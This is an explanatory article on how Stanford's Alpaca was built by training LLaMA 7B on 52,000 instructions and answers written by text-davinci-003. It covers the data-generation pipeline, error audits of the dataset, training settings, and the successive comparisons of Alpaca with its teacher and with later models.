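# Training a small language model on a stronger model's answers: Stanford Alpaca and whether data quality outweighs dataset size

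## Base models, instruction tuning, teachers and students

Stanford Alpaca is a language model that researchers at Stanford University announced in March 2023. They started from LLaMA 7B, a Meta model that could continue a text but had no training in following instructions, and trained it on 52,000 instructions and answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a stronger commercial model. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues report in *Alpaca* that this cost less than $600 and that the model did about as well as text-davinci-003 in their own small blind test. Researchers have since debated what a small model gains from a stronger model's text, and whether a few good examples help it more than many ordinary ones.

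### Base models

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text produced by a program called a tokenizer. A short common word is usually one token and a rare word several. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a tokenizer that splits every number into single digits and represents characters outside its vocabulary as raw bytes.

Given a run of tokens, a causal language model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. "Causal" means only that each prediction depends on the tokens before it and never on those after it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

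$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

To generate text, a program picks a token using the model's predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of text. A model with only this training is a base model. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on base models, uses the same definition.

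This objective favours whatever text would plausibly come next, whether or not it answers a question. Training text contains lists of questions, so a base model may respond to a question with more questions, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes some continuations by GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 produced three more story prompts. Another asked what a list named C was for in a piece of code, and GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options instead of an answer. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and they add that GPT-3 can answer the code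 question but does so about half the time. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 predicts the pattern the prompt would fit on some random web page.

Instruction tuning can have a large effect. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 on 119 kinds of task and scored its responses by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The base model scored 6.8. After training on instructions and responses, it scored 39.9. Much of the base model's output was irrelevant or repetitive, and it continued after the answer should have ended.

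Some newer base models already answer questions before any instruction tuning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports a test in which several base models received questions with no special formatting, and another model classified each output as an answer or a continuation. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so the paper calls it "nearly pure". A small dataset that seems to teach a recent Qwen model to answer questions may therefore be teaching it very little, whereas LLaMA had more to learn in 2023. *FineInstructions* (2026) pre-trains a model from scratch on synthetic instructions and answers alone, which removes the traditional base stage.

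### Instruction tuning and its loss

Instruction tuning continues the training of a base model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. One pair might be the instruction "Give the opposite of the word 'hot'" and the response "Cold." A program puts each pair into a fixed template that marks where the instruction and the response begin, then adds a marker at the end of the response.

The model still predicts the next token. What changes is which tokens count towards the loss, the number that training pushes down. In ordinary instruction tuning only the response tokens count. For an instruction $I$ and a response of tokens $C_1,\dots,C_n$, the loss is

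$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(C_t\mid I,C_1,\dots,C_{t-1})$$

The response "Cold." makes three tokens if the word, the full stop and the end marker count as one each. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the sum comes out like this:

| Response token | Probability before training | Loss before | Probability after training | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
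| . | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| end marker | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole response | 0.0125 | 4.38 | 0.684 | 0.38 |

In this example, the end marker accounts for more than half of the loss before training. That matches what Wang and colleagues saw in GPT-3, which tended to keep generating text after an answer.

Leaving the instruction tokens out of the loss is a convention. Wang and colleagues gave them a weight of zero because that worked better in their case. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes including them, except for the template's markers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives instruction and response tokens adjustable weights, rather than fixing them at the usual zero and one.

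The formula doesn't measure whether a response is true, so if the response in the pair were "Warm.", training would make "Warm" more probable. During training, the model predicts each token using the earlier tokens of the response in the dataset, never tokens it has generated itself, so it isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes.

Instruction tuning also uses far less computation than pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues report that fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 on human-written responses took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.13% of the 3,640 used for pre-training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concluded that the company's training, which included a further stage based on human ratings, mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. This inference from the amounts of data and computation is plausible, but OpenAI did not directly measure what the training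 had added.

When a stronger model writes the responses, that model is the teacher, the model being trained is the student, and the instruction-response pairs are distilled data. For Alpaca, text-davinci-003 was the teacher and LLaMA 7B the student. The student trains only on the teacher's text, whereas in classical knowledge distillation it also learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to tokens the teacher did not choose. When the teacher is a commercial model whose probabilities and weights (its parameters) are unavailable, researchers call the method imitation.

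### What academics lacked before Alpaca

The alternative to a teacher model was to pay people to write the responses, which was expensive. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who had all passed a screening test, to build the data for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. They wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, a source that no university had. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) cites an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for each human-written example, not counting the cost of designing the tasks, compared with one or two cents for an example from a model. At those rates, 52,000 human-written examples would have cost between $26,000 and $52,000. Wang and colleagues generated a dataset with the same number of instructions for about $600.

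Human-labelled examples still cost far more than synthetic ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost at about $1.30 for a human-labelled example and one to two cents for a synthetic one. Their examples are preference data, in which a label marks the better of two responses, so the figures are not strictly comparable with the older ones.

Free public datasets existed, some of them large, but they consisted mostly of tasks that researchers like because a program can mark them, such as classifying a sentence or answering a question from a passage. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. Human raters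 scored both models slightly below a GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on its contractors' responses to about 13,000 prompts. This is an early case of a small dataset beating a much larger one, although the small dataset was also more like the test.

Academics also lacked a good base model. Several open models were available, including OPT, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, but Touvron and colleagues judged that none could compete with the better closed models, such as Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Taori and colleagues named getting a strong base model and good instruction data as the two obstacles to training an instruction-following model on an academic budget.

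Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. It is a family of four base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, which Meta trained on 1.0 to 1.4 trillion tokens of publicly available text. The version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests, though it is less than a tenth of the size.

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on November 28, 2022. It had trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model to give responses that a second model predicts people will rate highly. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* found that text-davinci-003 wrote summaries about 65% longer than its predecessor's. OpenAI set the model's retirement for January 4, 2024.

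### Benchmarks and preference comparisons

Researchers measure the results of such training in two ways, and the two can disagree.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers or an automatic check. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, GSM8K of school math word problems, and HumanEval of programming problems checked by running the model's code against tests. Evaluators can test even a base model by putting a few solved examples before the question, so that an answer is the natural continuation, or by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. LLaMA 7B, the student model that was trained to make Alpaca, started out weak at arithmetic reasoning. It solved 11.0% of the GSM8K problems, while the 65-billion-parameter version solved 50.9%.

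Many instructions, such as a request for an email or a story, have no single right answer. To compare models on these, evaluators show a person two responses to the same instruction and ask which is better. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of cases. People differ over such choices, and OpenAI's trained raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

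An LLM judge is a language model that rates answers in place of a person, at far lower cost. Banerjee and colleagues checked theirs against two of the paper's authors, using 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. On general helpfulness, the two people agreed with each other in 80% of cases, and the judge agreed with them in 72% and 76%. On summaries, the two people agreed in 60% of cases, and the judge agreed with them in 78% and 66%. These rates are respectable, but 50 comparisons is a small sample, and agreement with two people does not rule out a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

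Raters strongly preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's, but early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several benchmarks, including two reading-comprehension tests and translation from French to English. OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing pre-training text back into the training. Similarly, a student model that ties with its teacher in preference comparisons may do much worse than the teacher on problems with a right answer.

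### Three meanings of "better data"

People who say that better data matters more than more data can mean different things by "better". One meaning is that more of the responses are correct. In Wang and colleagues' paper, one author checked 200 examples generated by GPT-3 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were correct and acceptable. Training on this data still produced the jump from 6.8 to 39.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the faulty responses were useful guidance because they were partly right or at least had the right form.

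"Better" can also mean covering more of the tasks and topics that users will bring. A dataset can have only correct responses and still contain little except classification, which was roughly the problem with the public collections.

Better data can also mean data from a better teacher. Wang and colleagues kept their instructions and inputs, had text-davinci-003 write new responses to all of them, and trained GPT-3 on the result. In human ratings, this model did 10% better than the one trained on the original responses. The new responses were presumably more often correct, but they may well have differed in length and style too, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from correctness rather than something else about the teacher.

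## How the 52,000 Alpaca examples were generated

The Stanford researchers adapted Self-Instruct, the method Wang and colleagues had used to make GPT-3 write the examples it was then trained on. They also had a model write both the tasks and the answers, but they used a stronger model than the one being trained and removed several steps.

### Self-Instruct step by step

Self-Instruct starts from 175 seed tasks that Wang and colleagues wrote with their labmates at the University of Washington. Each seed task has an instruction, a response and sometimes an input, which is the material the instruction applies to. For the instruction "Sort the given list ascendingly", the input is a list of numbers and the response is the sorted list. Wang and colleagues call an input with its response an instance, and one instruction can have several instances.

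The seeds form a pool. A program then repeats four steps, calling davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, for the writing.

1. The program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two that the model generated earlier. It lists them as tasks 1 to 8 and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". As a base model, davinci carries on the list with another task. The program stops the output at task 16, so one call yields at most seven new instructions.
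2. For each new instruction, the program asks the model whether it is a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of possible answers. The prompt contains 31 seed instructions with the question already answered, 12 of them classification tasks and 19 not.
3. The model writes instances. For most tasks it writes the input first and then the response. For a classification task it writes a possible answer first, and then an input that fits it.
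4. The program filters the results and adds the surviving instructions to the pool.

Classification tasks need the reversed order, starting from the possible answers and generating an input for each, because davinci's inputs otherwise tended to favour one answer. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, davinci mostly wrote correct sentences, so the training data would have contained few errors.

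Simple filters drop instructions that are too long or too short, and those with words such as "image" or "graph", since a text model usually can't carry them out. They also drop responses that only repeat the input, and instances that give different responses to the same input. Wang and colleagues ended up with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances.

### The overlap filter

The main filter limits repetition. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every instruction already there is below 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues also used ROUGE-L to score responses against reference answers.

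The "L" refers to the longest common subsequence, which Hyperskill's *ROUGE* defines as the longest run of words that two texts share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. For two instructions $a$ and $b$ with $|a|$ and $|b|$ words, the usual form of the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b)=\frac{2\times \text{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}$$

where LCS is the number of words in that subsequence. Identical instructions score 1, and instructions with no word in common score 0.

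Suppose the pool contains "Sort the given list ascendingly" and the model proposes "Sort the given list alphabetically". Each has five words, and they share four in the same order, so the score is 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.8. The program rejects the new instruction, although it describes a different task. If the model instead proposes "Sort the given numbers in increasing order", it shares only "sort the given" with the instruction in the pool. The score is 2 × 3 / (5 + 7) = 0.5, so the program admits a rewording of a task it already has. The filter makes both errors because ROUGE-L compares wording rather than meaning.

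### What Stanford changed

Stanford's notes published with the code list five changes to Self-Instruct: a different model, a new prompt, larger batches, no separate treatment of classification tasks, and one instance per instruction. The code, *generate_instruction* from the group's GitHub account tatsu-lab, contains a few other changes.

| | Self-Instruct | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the data | davinci, a base model | text-davinci-003, already trained to follow instructions |
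| Examples in each prompt | Eight instructions, six human and two generated | Three complete seed tasks |
| Most new items per call | 7 instructions | 16 complete records |
| Separate classification branch | Yes | No |
| Unique instructions | 52,445 | 52,002 |
| Instances | 82,439 | 52,002 |
| Average response | 19 words | 44 words |
| Cost of generation | About $600 | Under $500 |

Stanford could state what it wanted in the new prompt because text-davinci-003 follows instructions. With davinci, Wang and colleagues had to start a list and let the model continue it. Stanford asked for 20 varied tasks that a language model could do. The tasks should avoid repeating a verb, mix questions with commands and cover different types of work. Inputs should be realistic, and responses should stay under 100 words. Stanford notes a slight error in the prompt and points to a correction for anyone who wants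 to reuse it.

The word limit in the prompt probably made Alpaca's answers shorter. Taori and colleagues observed that these answers are typically shorter than ChatGPT's and attributed this to text-davinci-003's short outputs. But they had also instructed text-davinci-003 to keep its responses short, so some of that brevity may come from the prompt rather than the model's usual style.

Stanford describes the larger batches as 20 instructions at once. In practice, the three seed tasks fill the first three places in the list, and the program stops the output when it reaches number 20, which leaves room for 16 new records. A single call produces each record's instruction, input and response. Self-Instruct needed a further call to classify each instruction and another to write its instances, each with a long prompt full of examples. Alpaca's prompt is also long, but the program sends it once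 for up to 16 finished records.

Stanford spent less than $500 to generate 52,002 records, or under one cent each. Self-Instruct's 82,439 instances cost about 0.7 cents each, so Alpaca was clearly cheaper per instruction but not necessarily per record. Alpaca's responses are more than twice as long, however, so Stanford got more text for its money.

One of the changes missing from Stanford's list is that the code draws the prompt's examples only from the 175 human-written seeds, rather than generated records. A strange record from an early batch therefore can't influence later batches, as it could in Self-Instruct. The drawback is that new records can't make later prompts more varied, so variety has to come from the rules, different combinations of three seeds (about 878,000) and chance.

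Alpaca's generation is more random than Self-Instruct's because it uses a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. For Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues generated instances at temperature 0, where the model takes the most probable token. Alpaca's code defaults to 1, where the model samples tokens according to their probabilities. The randomness helps produce varied tasks, but the same call also generates the responses, so the model may sample a wrong digit where its most probable digit was right.

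Dropping the classification branch removed the protection against one-sided answers. The damage may be limited because Alpaca has only one instance per instruction, so the student is never trained on ten correct sentences for the same grammar task. Each instruction also comes with at most one input, and only about 40% of the records have one.

Stanford also reported that its data were much more diverse than Self-Instruct's, based on a chart of the main verbs in the instructions and their objects. Wang and colleagues had made a similar chart for Self-Instruct, in which the 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for 14% of the instructions. A chart like this is a reasonable first check on coverage, but Stanford had explicitly told the model in its new prompt not to repeat verbs, so the verbs would probably be more varied even if the tasks were not.

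### One record from prompt to dataset

*DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) includes an Alpaca record that asks for the mean of five numbers. The published data don't show which seed tasks were in the prompt for any record, but suppose the program drew the ones on exercises for losing belly fat, on converting 85°F to Celsius and on sorting a list.

The program writes the rules, adds the three seeds as items 1 to 3, each with its input and response, and ends the prompt with "4. Instruction:". The model continues with "Calculate the mean of the numbers 3, 4, 6, 10, 11". It then marks the input as empty, writes a response, and goes on to item 5.

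When the call ends, the program splits the text into records and discards any that lack one of the three fields. It then checks the instruction. This one has 11 words, within the allowed range of 4 to 150. It contains none of the 18 banned words and phrases, such as "picture", "map" and "music", and it doesn't begin with "Write a program", which Stanford excluded because text-davinci-003 used that opening so often.

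Next, the program computes the ROUGE-L overlap between this instruction and every seed and every record kept so far. By the end of the run, that is more than 50,000 comparisons for a single candidate. No score is above 0.7, so the program saves the record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Calculate the mean of the numbers 3, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Input | Empty |
| Output | A mean of 6.4, with working that adds the numbers to 34 and divides by 5 |

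The total of 34 is right, but 34 divided by 5 is 6.8. The program doesn't check the response, so the wrong answer and its working went into the training data.

### How many of the examples are wrong

The best-known error figures come from a different dataset than Alpaca's. Wang and colleagues checked 200 examples generated by davinci and found that 92% of the instructions passed, but only 58% of the responses did. The input suited the instruction in 79% of cases, and all three parts were valid in 54%. With a sample of this size, the 54% figure could easily be off by seven percentage points in either direction.

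Some of these failures are typical of a base model. When asked "What is your salary?", davinci responded with a few lines of code that return a salary. These findings describe only the davinci data. There is no good reason to apply the 54% figure to Alpaca's data, as people sometimes do, because that data came from a better model with a different prompt.

Stanford did not publish its own audit. In their datasheet, *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues warned only that some instructions may not make sense and so have no good response.

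The largest check came from Huawei. For *CoachLM*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) had 17 language experts review 6,000 randomly chosen Alpaca records and improve the weak ones, to train a model that revises instruction data. The experts first set aside 1,088 records. Of these, 41.7% had a missing or useless input, such as a placeholder instead of a link to an article, and 6.5% needed images, video or audio. A text model could not properly answer these records, which number about 525, or nearly 9% of the sample. The experts set aside the rest of the 1,088 because they were too specialized, too laborious to rewrite or unsafe, and many of those may have been correct.

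Of the remaining 4,912 records, the experts revised 2,301, or 46.8%. It would be a mistake to read this as an error rate. The experts had to make every improvement they could, and their criteria included warmth and richness of detail. Liu and colleagues sorted the revised responses by the main kind of change:

| Main change to the response | Share of revised responses | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
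| Adding depth, explanation or reasoning | 43.7% | 1,006 |
| Rewriting for fluency, relevance or logic | 24.5% | 564 |
| Improving layout or tone | 23.3% | 536 |
| Correcting facts, calculations or common sense | 6.7% | 154 |
| Other changes, including safety | 1.9% | 44 |

The 154 corrections amount to about 3% of the 4,912 records. Some of the 564 rewritten responses must also have been wrong or off the point, while others were merely clumsy. Counting all of them as wrong would raise the share to about 15%. A rough guess is therefore that between 3% and 15% of these responses had a serious fault, on top of the 9% of the original sample that no text model could answer. The categories behind this estimate were made for another purpose, and a factual error in a response that the experts mainly expanded would be missed. Still, the estimate suggests far fewer bad responses than in the davinci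 data, as one would expect from the better model.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues looked at fewer records but described the faults more exactly. They took 300 Alpaca records that are absent from a later, cleaned version of the dataset and paired each with the most similar record in that version. Three of the authors compared the two without knowing which was which. They counted a record as faulty only if all three agreed, after discussion, that the other was clearly preferable. They found 146 faulty records:

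| Type of fault | Records | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 77 | Leftover text such as "no input", or a response that repeats the instruction |
| Needs more than text | 29 | An image to describe or a web page to read |
| Wrong fact or arithmetic | 14 | The mean of 6.4 |
| Other incorrect output | 13 | No response at all, or code in place of the number requested |
| Missing or unclear information | 13 | Ten fruits to sort into three categories that nobody has named |

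These counts don't give an error rate for Alpaca either, because the 300 records came from the part of the dataset that volunteers had already changed or removed. A few of the faulty records may also come from the cleaned version. The high count for noise partly reflects what the volunteers were looking for.

One record in the second group asks for a summary of a *New York Times* article but supplies only a web address. The teacher could not open the page but wrote a summary anyway, and instruction tuning makes the student more likely to respond the same way. Weber-Genzel and colleagues similarly count cases with missing information as errors, because the model should ask for what it lacks instead of making it up. A record like this may do more harm than the wrong mean, because the student could repeat the habit on many other requests.

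### Which errors the overlap filter can catch

The overlap filter only removes instructions whose wording is too close to that of an earlier one. It does this reliably, and all 52,002 instructions are unique. But it doesn't check the input or the response, so the record above would have had the same overlap score if its response had been 6.8. An impossible request also passes if its wording differs enough from earlier instructions.

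Gaps in the simpler filters let through most of the other faults. The list of banned words contains "picture" and "image" but not "photo", and Liu and colleagues quote an Alpaca record that asks for a list of the products in a photo. The program checks only the instruction for these words, so it doesn't catch an input that is only a web address. It removes the marker for an empty input only when the model spells it exactly as the prompt does, which explains at least some of the leftover "no input" text. It doesn't check whether the response is empty, and it lacks Self-Instruct's rule against responses that repeat the input.

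The instruction to stop at number 20 can cut a response short, because the program ends the output wherever the characters "20." appear, including in a sentence that ends with the year 2020. The program discards an unfinished last record only if the model reached its length limit, so it would keep the shortened response.

### The cleaned version

According to the Stanford datasheet, there was no plan to update the dataset, and volunteers took over correcting it. The engineer Gene Ruebsamen started a public project, AlpacaDataCleaned, on March 21, 2023, the month Alpaca was released. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue of software projects, lists 175 sets of changes to the project by 11 contributors, the latest in March 2026.

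The volunteers corrected some records by hand and many others with rules that search for patterns in the text. These rules work well for empty responses, stray markers and inconsistent formats, but much less well for irrelevant responses and instructions that nobody could carry out, both of which Liu and colleagues found in the original data. Weber-Genzel and colleagues call the cleaned dataset "partially corrected", which seems fair.

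The 52,002 examples cost less than $500 to generate, but correcting them thoroughly by hand would have taken about 1,100 person-days. This estimate assumes the rate of Liu and colleagues' experts, who spent 129 person-days on their 6,000 records, including the rewriting.

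## Training Alpaca and comparing it with its teacher

Stanford trained LLaMA 7B on all 52,002 records, including the faulty ones. The team then compared the resulting model, Alpaca, with its teacher, text-davinci-003, and reported a near tie.

### The training run

Stanford's template for the records opens with the words "Below is an instruction that describes a task", followed by a request for a suitable response. The instruction follows under its own heading, and the prompt ends with a "Response" heading, where the model starts writing. A second version adds a heading for the input in records that have one.

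Stanford published its settings for the 7B model and for a larger version built on LLaMA 13B:

| Setting | Alpaca 7B | Alpaca 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 3 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 512 | 512 |

With a batch size of 128, the program updates the parameters after every 128 examples. One pass through the data takes about 406 updates, so the whole 7B run took about 1,200. The learning rate scales how far each update moves the parameters. The length limit covers the template, instruction, input and response together, and it probably cut off few examples, since the responses are short.

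Stanford did not search for the best values for these settings. It notes, for example, that it had not tested whether 128 was the best batch size. According to the Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card*, the group trained only one model of each size, so it did not know how much the results would vary between runs.

Stanford estimated that training all seven billion parameters takes about 112 GB of memory, because the program stores four four-byte values for each parameter. An Nvidia A100, the processor Stanford used, has at most 80 GB, so the program split the work across several. The first run took three hours on eight A100s, and Taori and colleagues put the cost at under $100. They noted that training could be more efficient, and *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) later repeated it with the same settings in 80 minutes on four A100s, less than a quarter of the processor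 time.

Other people soon made their own versions. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine* (2023) that the company Replicate had trained a copy by March 16, three days after the announcement. Another developer, Eric J. Wang, published Alpaca-LoRA, which was made by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that it could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card.

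The often-quoted $600 covers the cost of the data and this training run, but not the pre-training of LLaMA, which Meta had already paid for.

### The blind comparison

For the test, Taori and colleagues used a set of 252 instructions that Wang and colleagues had written to evaluate Self-Instruct. The instructions cover areas where Wang and colleagues thought people might use a language model, such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Five student authors of Alpaca compared pairs of responses to the same instruction, one from Alpaca and one from text-davinci-003, and picked the better one without knowing which model had written it. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

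Taori and colleagues do not say what happened to the other 73 instructions, though some may have ended in ties. They also do not report how often the five judges agreed.

The 179 decided comparisons are a sample, and another sample of similar instructions would have given a somewhat different count. The usual 95% interval for Alpaca's share of the wins is

$$0.503\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.503\times0.497}{179}}=0.503\pm0.073$$

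or about 43% to 58%. At the lower end, text-davinci-003 would win four comparisons for every three that Alpaca won. The test therefore makes a large gap unlikely on instructions like these, but it can't distinguish a tie from a moderate lead for either model. Narrowing the margin to three percentage points would take about 1,070 decided comparisons.

The interval covers only chance in the choice of instructions, not possible bias in the judges, who were students who had built one of the two models. Judging blind prevented open favouritism, but the students had spent weeks with text-davinci-003's answers and may have come to see its style as correct. Wang and colleagues chose their judges more carefully. They asked the people who wrote the instructions to judge the responses, because some of the tasks, such as turning formal logic into plain language, are too hard for ordinary raters. Even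 so, agreement on their four-level scale was only moderate, at 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The test instructions probably also suited Alpaca. Wang and colleagues wrote both these instructions and the seed tasks for Alpaca's data. They wrote the seed tasks without reference to the test, so the test did not leak into the training data, but the two sets reflect similar ideas about what people ask a language model to do. Each test consisted of a single instruction and response, with no follow-up questions. Most of the instructions called for a usable piece of text, and few required factual knowledge. A small model can write a good email without knowing much. A controlled study of imitation models later in 2023 examined how far such tests can mislead.

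### Failures the team reported

Taori and colleagues described several of Alpaca's failures in the announcement. The most common was hallucination, or stating something false as though it were true. They found it frequent "even compared to text-davinci-003", which counts against the idea that the two models were equally good. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca named Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city, which had been the capital until Dodoma replaced it in 1974.

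Alpaca could also write fluent misinformation on request, and the announcement includes an example about random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The team warned of toxic language and stereotypes, and noted that Alpaca had learned to give short answers from its teacher's examples.

Alpaca evidently could write fluent answers that were factually wrong. A judge who doesn't check the facts will notice the fluency and may miss the errors, so the 90 to 89 result and the reported hallucinations can both be accurate.

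### Release and withdrawal

The team released the dataset, the code that generated it and the training recipe, and put a demo online. It argued that the recipe alone showed what was possible, so publishing the rest added little risk, and that the release would help academics study the weaknesses of such models. It acknowledged that people with bad intentions could use the recipe too.

The demo used OpenAI's moderation service to screen out harmful content. It also watermarked Alpaca's output with a statistical pattern in the choice of words, so that others could detect with some probability that a text came from the model. The team expected people to get around both safeguards once they could run the model themselves.

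Stanford took the demo down on March 21, 2023, eight days after the announcement. The team cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and added that the demo had mostly served its purpose. Gizmodo also listed hallucinations as a reason. They may have played a part, but the team had already reported them at launch and didn't mention them in its closure notice.

Taori and colleagues barred commercial use of Alpaca because Meta had licensed LLaMA for non-commercial research only, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. Meta's licence also complicated the release of Alpaca's weights. Stanford eventually published only the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, so anyone who wanted to run Alpaca had to obtain LLaMA's weights first and add the difference to them.

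### The reaction in March 2023

Many readers accepted the comparison without question. Willison (2023) called such quality from the smallest LLaMA model "spectacular" in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, published on the day of the announcement. He quoted the announcement's opening, which then included the unqualified claim that Alpaca "behaves similarly" to text-davinci-003. The team later narrowed this claim to a preliminary evaluation of single-turn instruction following, which is much closer to what it had measured.

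Others saw a threat to the companies that sell access to models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher quoted in The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, argued that offering wide access to a model means "giving away your business crown jewels", because competitors can train a near-clone on its outputs without building their own fine-tuning dataset. He thought a ban in the terms of use might not help much, because no court had tested one and, even if a company enforced it, people would share the copies through BitTorrent.

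Tatsunori Hashimoto, the professor who advised the Alpaca team, told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck". He did not expect the work to change the dynamics between companies.

The two views are partly compatible. Yudkowsky was talking about the cost of fine-tuning data, and Alpaca showed that a few hundred dollars could replace much of that cost. But a near-clone also needs a base model as good as the original's, and the 90 to 89 result was not good evidence that LLaMA 7B was that good.

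### Later tests against the teacher

Alpaca's eight creators and one colleague ran a larger test two months later. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions, including the 252 from the first test. Crowd workers preferred Alpaca's response 40.7% of the time, with a standard error of 1.7 points. If the two tests had measured the same thing, sampling error would produce a gap this large between their results only about one time in fifty. The new judges and the added instructions probably account for part of the gap.

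This is better evidence than the original comparison because the judges had not built the model and the sample was more than four times as large. The instructions also seem realistic, since a range of models had almost the same relative scores on these 805 instructions as on 200 that people had typed into the Alpaca demo.

Alpaca still did well for its cost. Before instruction tuning, LLaMA 7B won only 6.5% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003. Dubois and colleagues also trained a version on 10,000 of the Alpaca records, and it won 44.3%. Its small lead over the full model could be due to chance, and a panel of LLM judges ranked the full model higher. But the other 42,000 records added little or nothing that the raters could see.

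On *AlpacaEval*, an automatic test built on the same 805 instructions and judged by GPT-4, Alpaca won 26.5% of the time against text-davinci-003. The drop from 40.7% is due more to the test than to Alpaca, because the teacher's answers were longer in this version, and both people and LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers. Another LLaMA 7B model from the AlpacaFarm project, trained further on human preferences, dropped by almost the same amount, from 55.1% to 41.2%.

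The next version of the test replaced text-davinci-003 with the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that Alpaca won 2.6% of these comparisons. They also estimated how often each model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's, and Alpaca's win rate rose to 5.9%.

| Source | Judge | Opponent | Alpaca 7B's win rate |
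|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues, March 2023 | Five student authors | text-davinci-003 | 50.3% of decided comparisons |
| Dubois and colleagues, May 2023 | Crowd workers | text-davinci-003 | 40.7% |
| *AlpacaEval* | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003, with longer answers | 26.5% |
| Dubois and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.6%, or 5.9% adjusted for length |

Alpaca did poorly on questions with a right answer. The copy that Chen and colleagues trained on the full dataset scored 40.9% on MMLU, where guessing would give about 25%, and solved 11.7% of the HumanEval problems. Touvron and colleagues report an MMLU score of 77.4% for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the same generation as Alpaca's teacher. The two tests may differ in their details, but hardly enough to explain a gap of more than 36 points. On this evidence, Alpaca knew far less than its teacher, although it came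 close in how it answered everyday requests.

### How far small models have moved on

Other models of Alpaca's size overtook it within months. *Mistral 7B*, published in October 2023, reports that its instruction-tuned model scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, where an LLM judge scores answers out of 10. Alpaca 13B, nearly twice the size, scored 4.53. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare anonymous models, Mistral's model had a rating of 1031 and Alpaca 13B had 914. By the usual formula for such ratings, Mistral's model would win about two in three comparisons with Alpaca.

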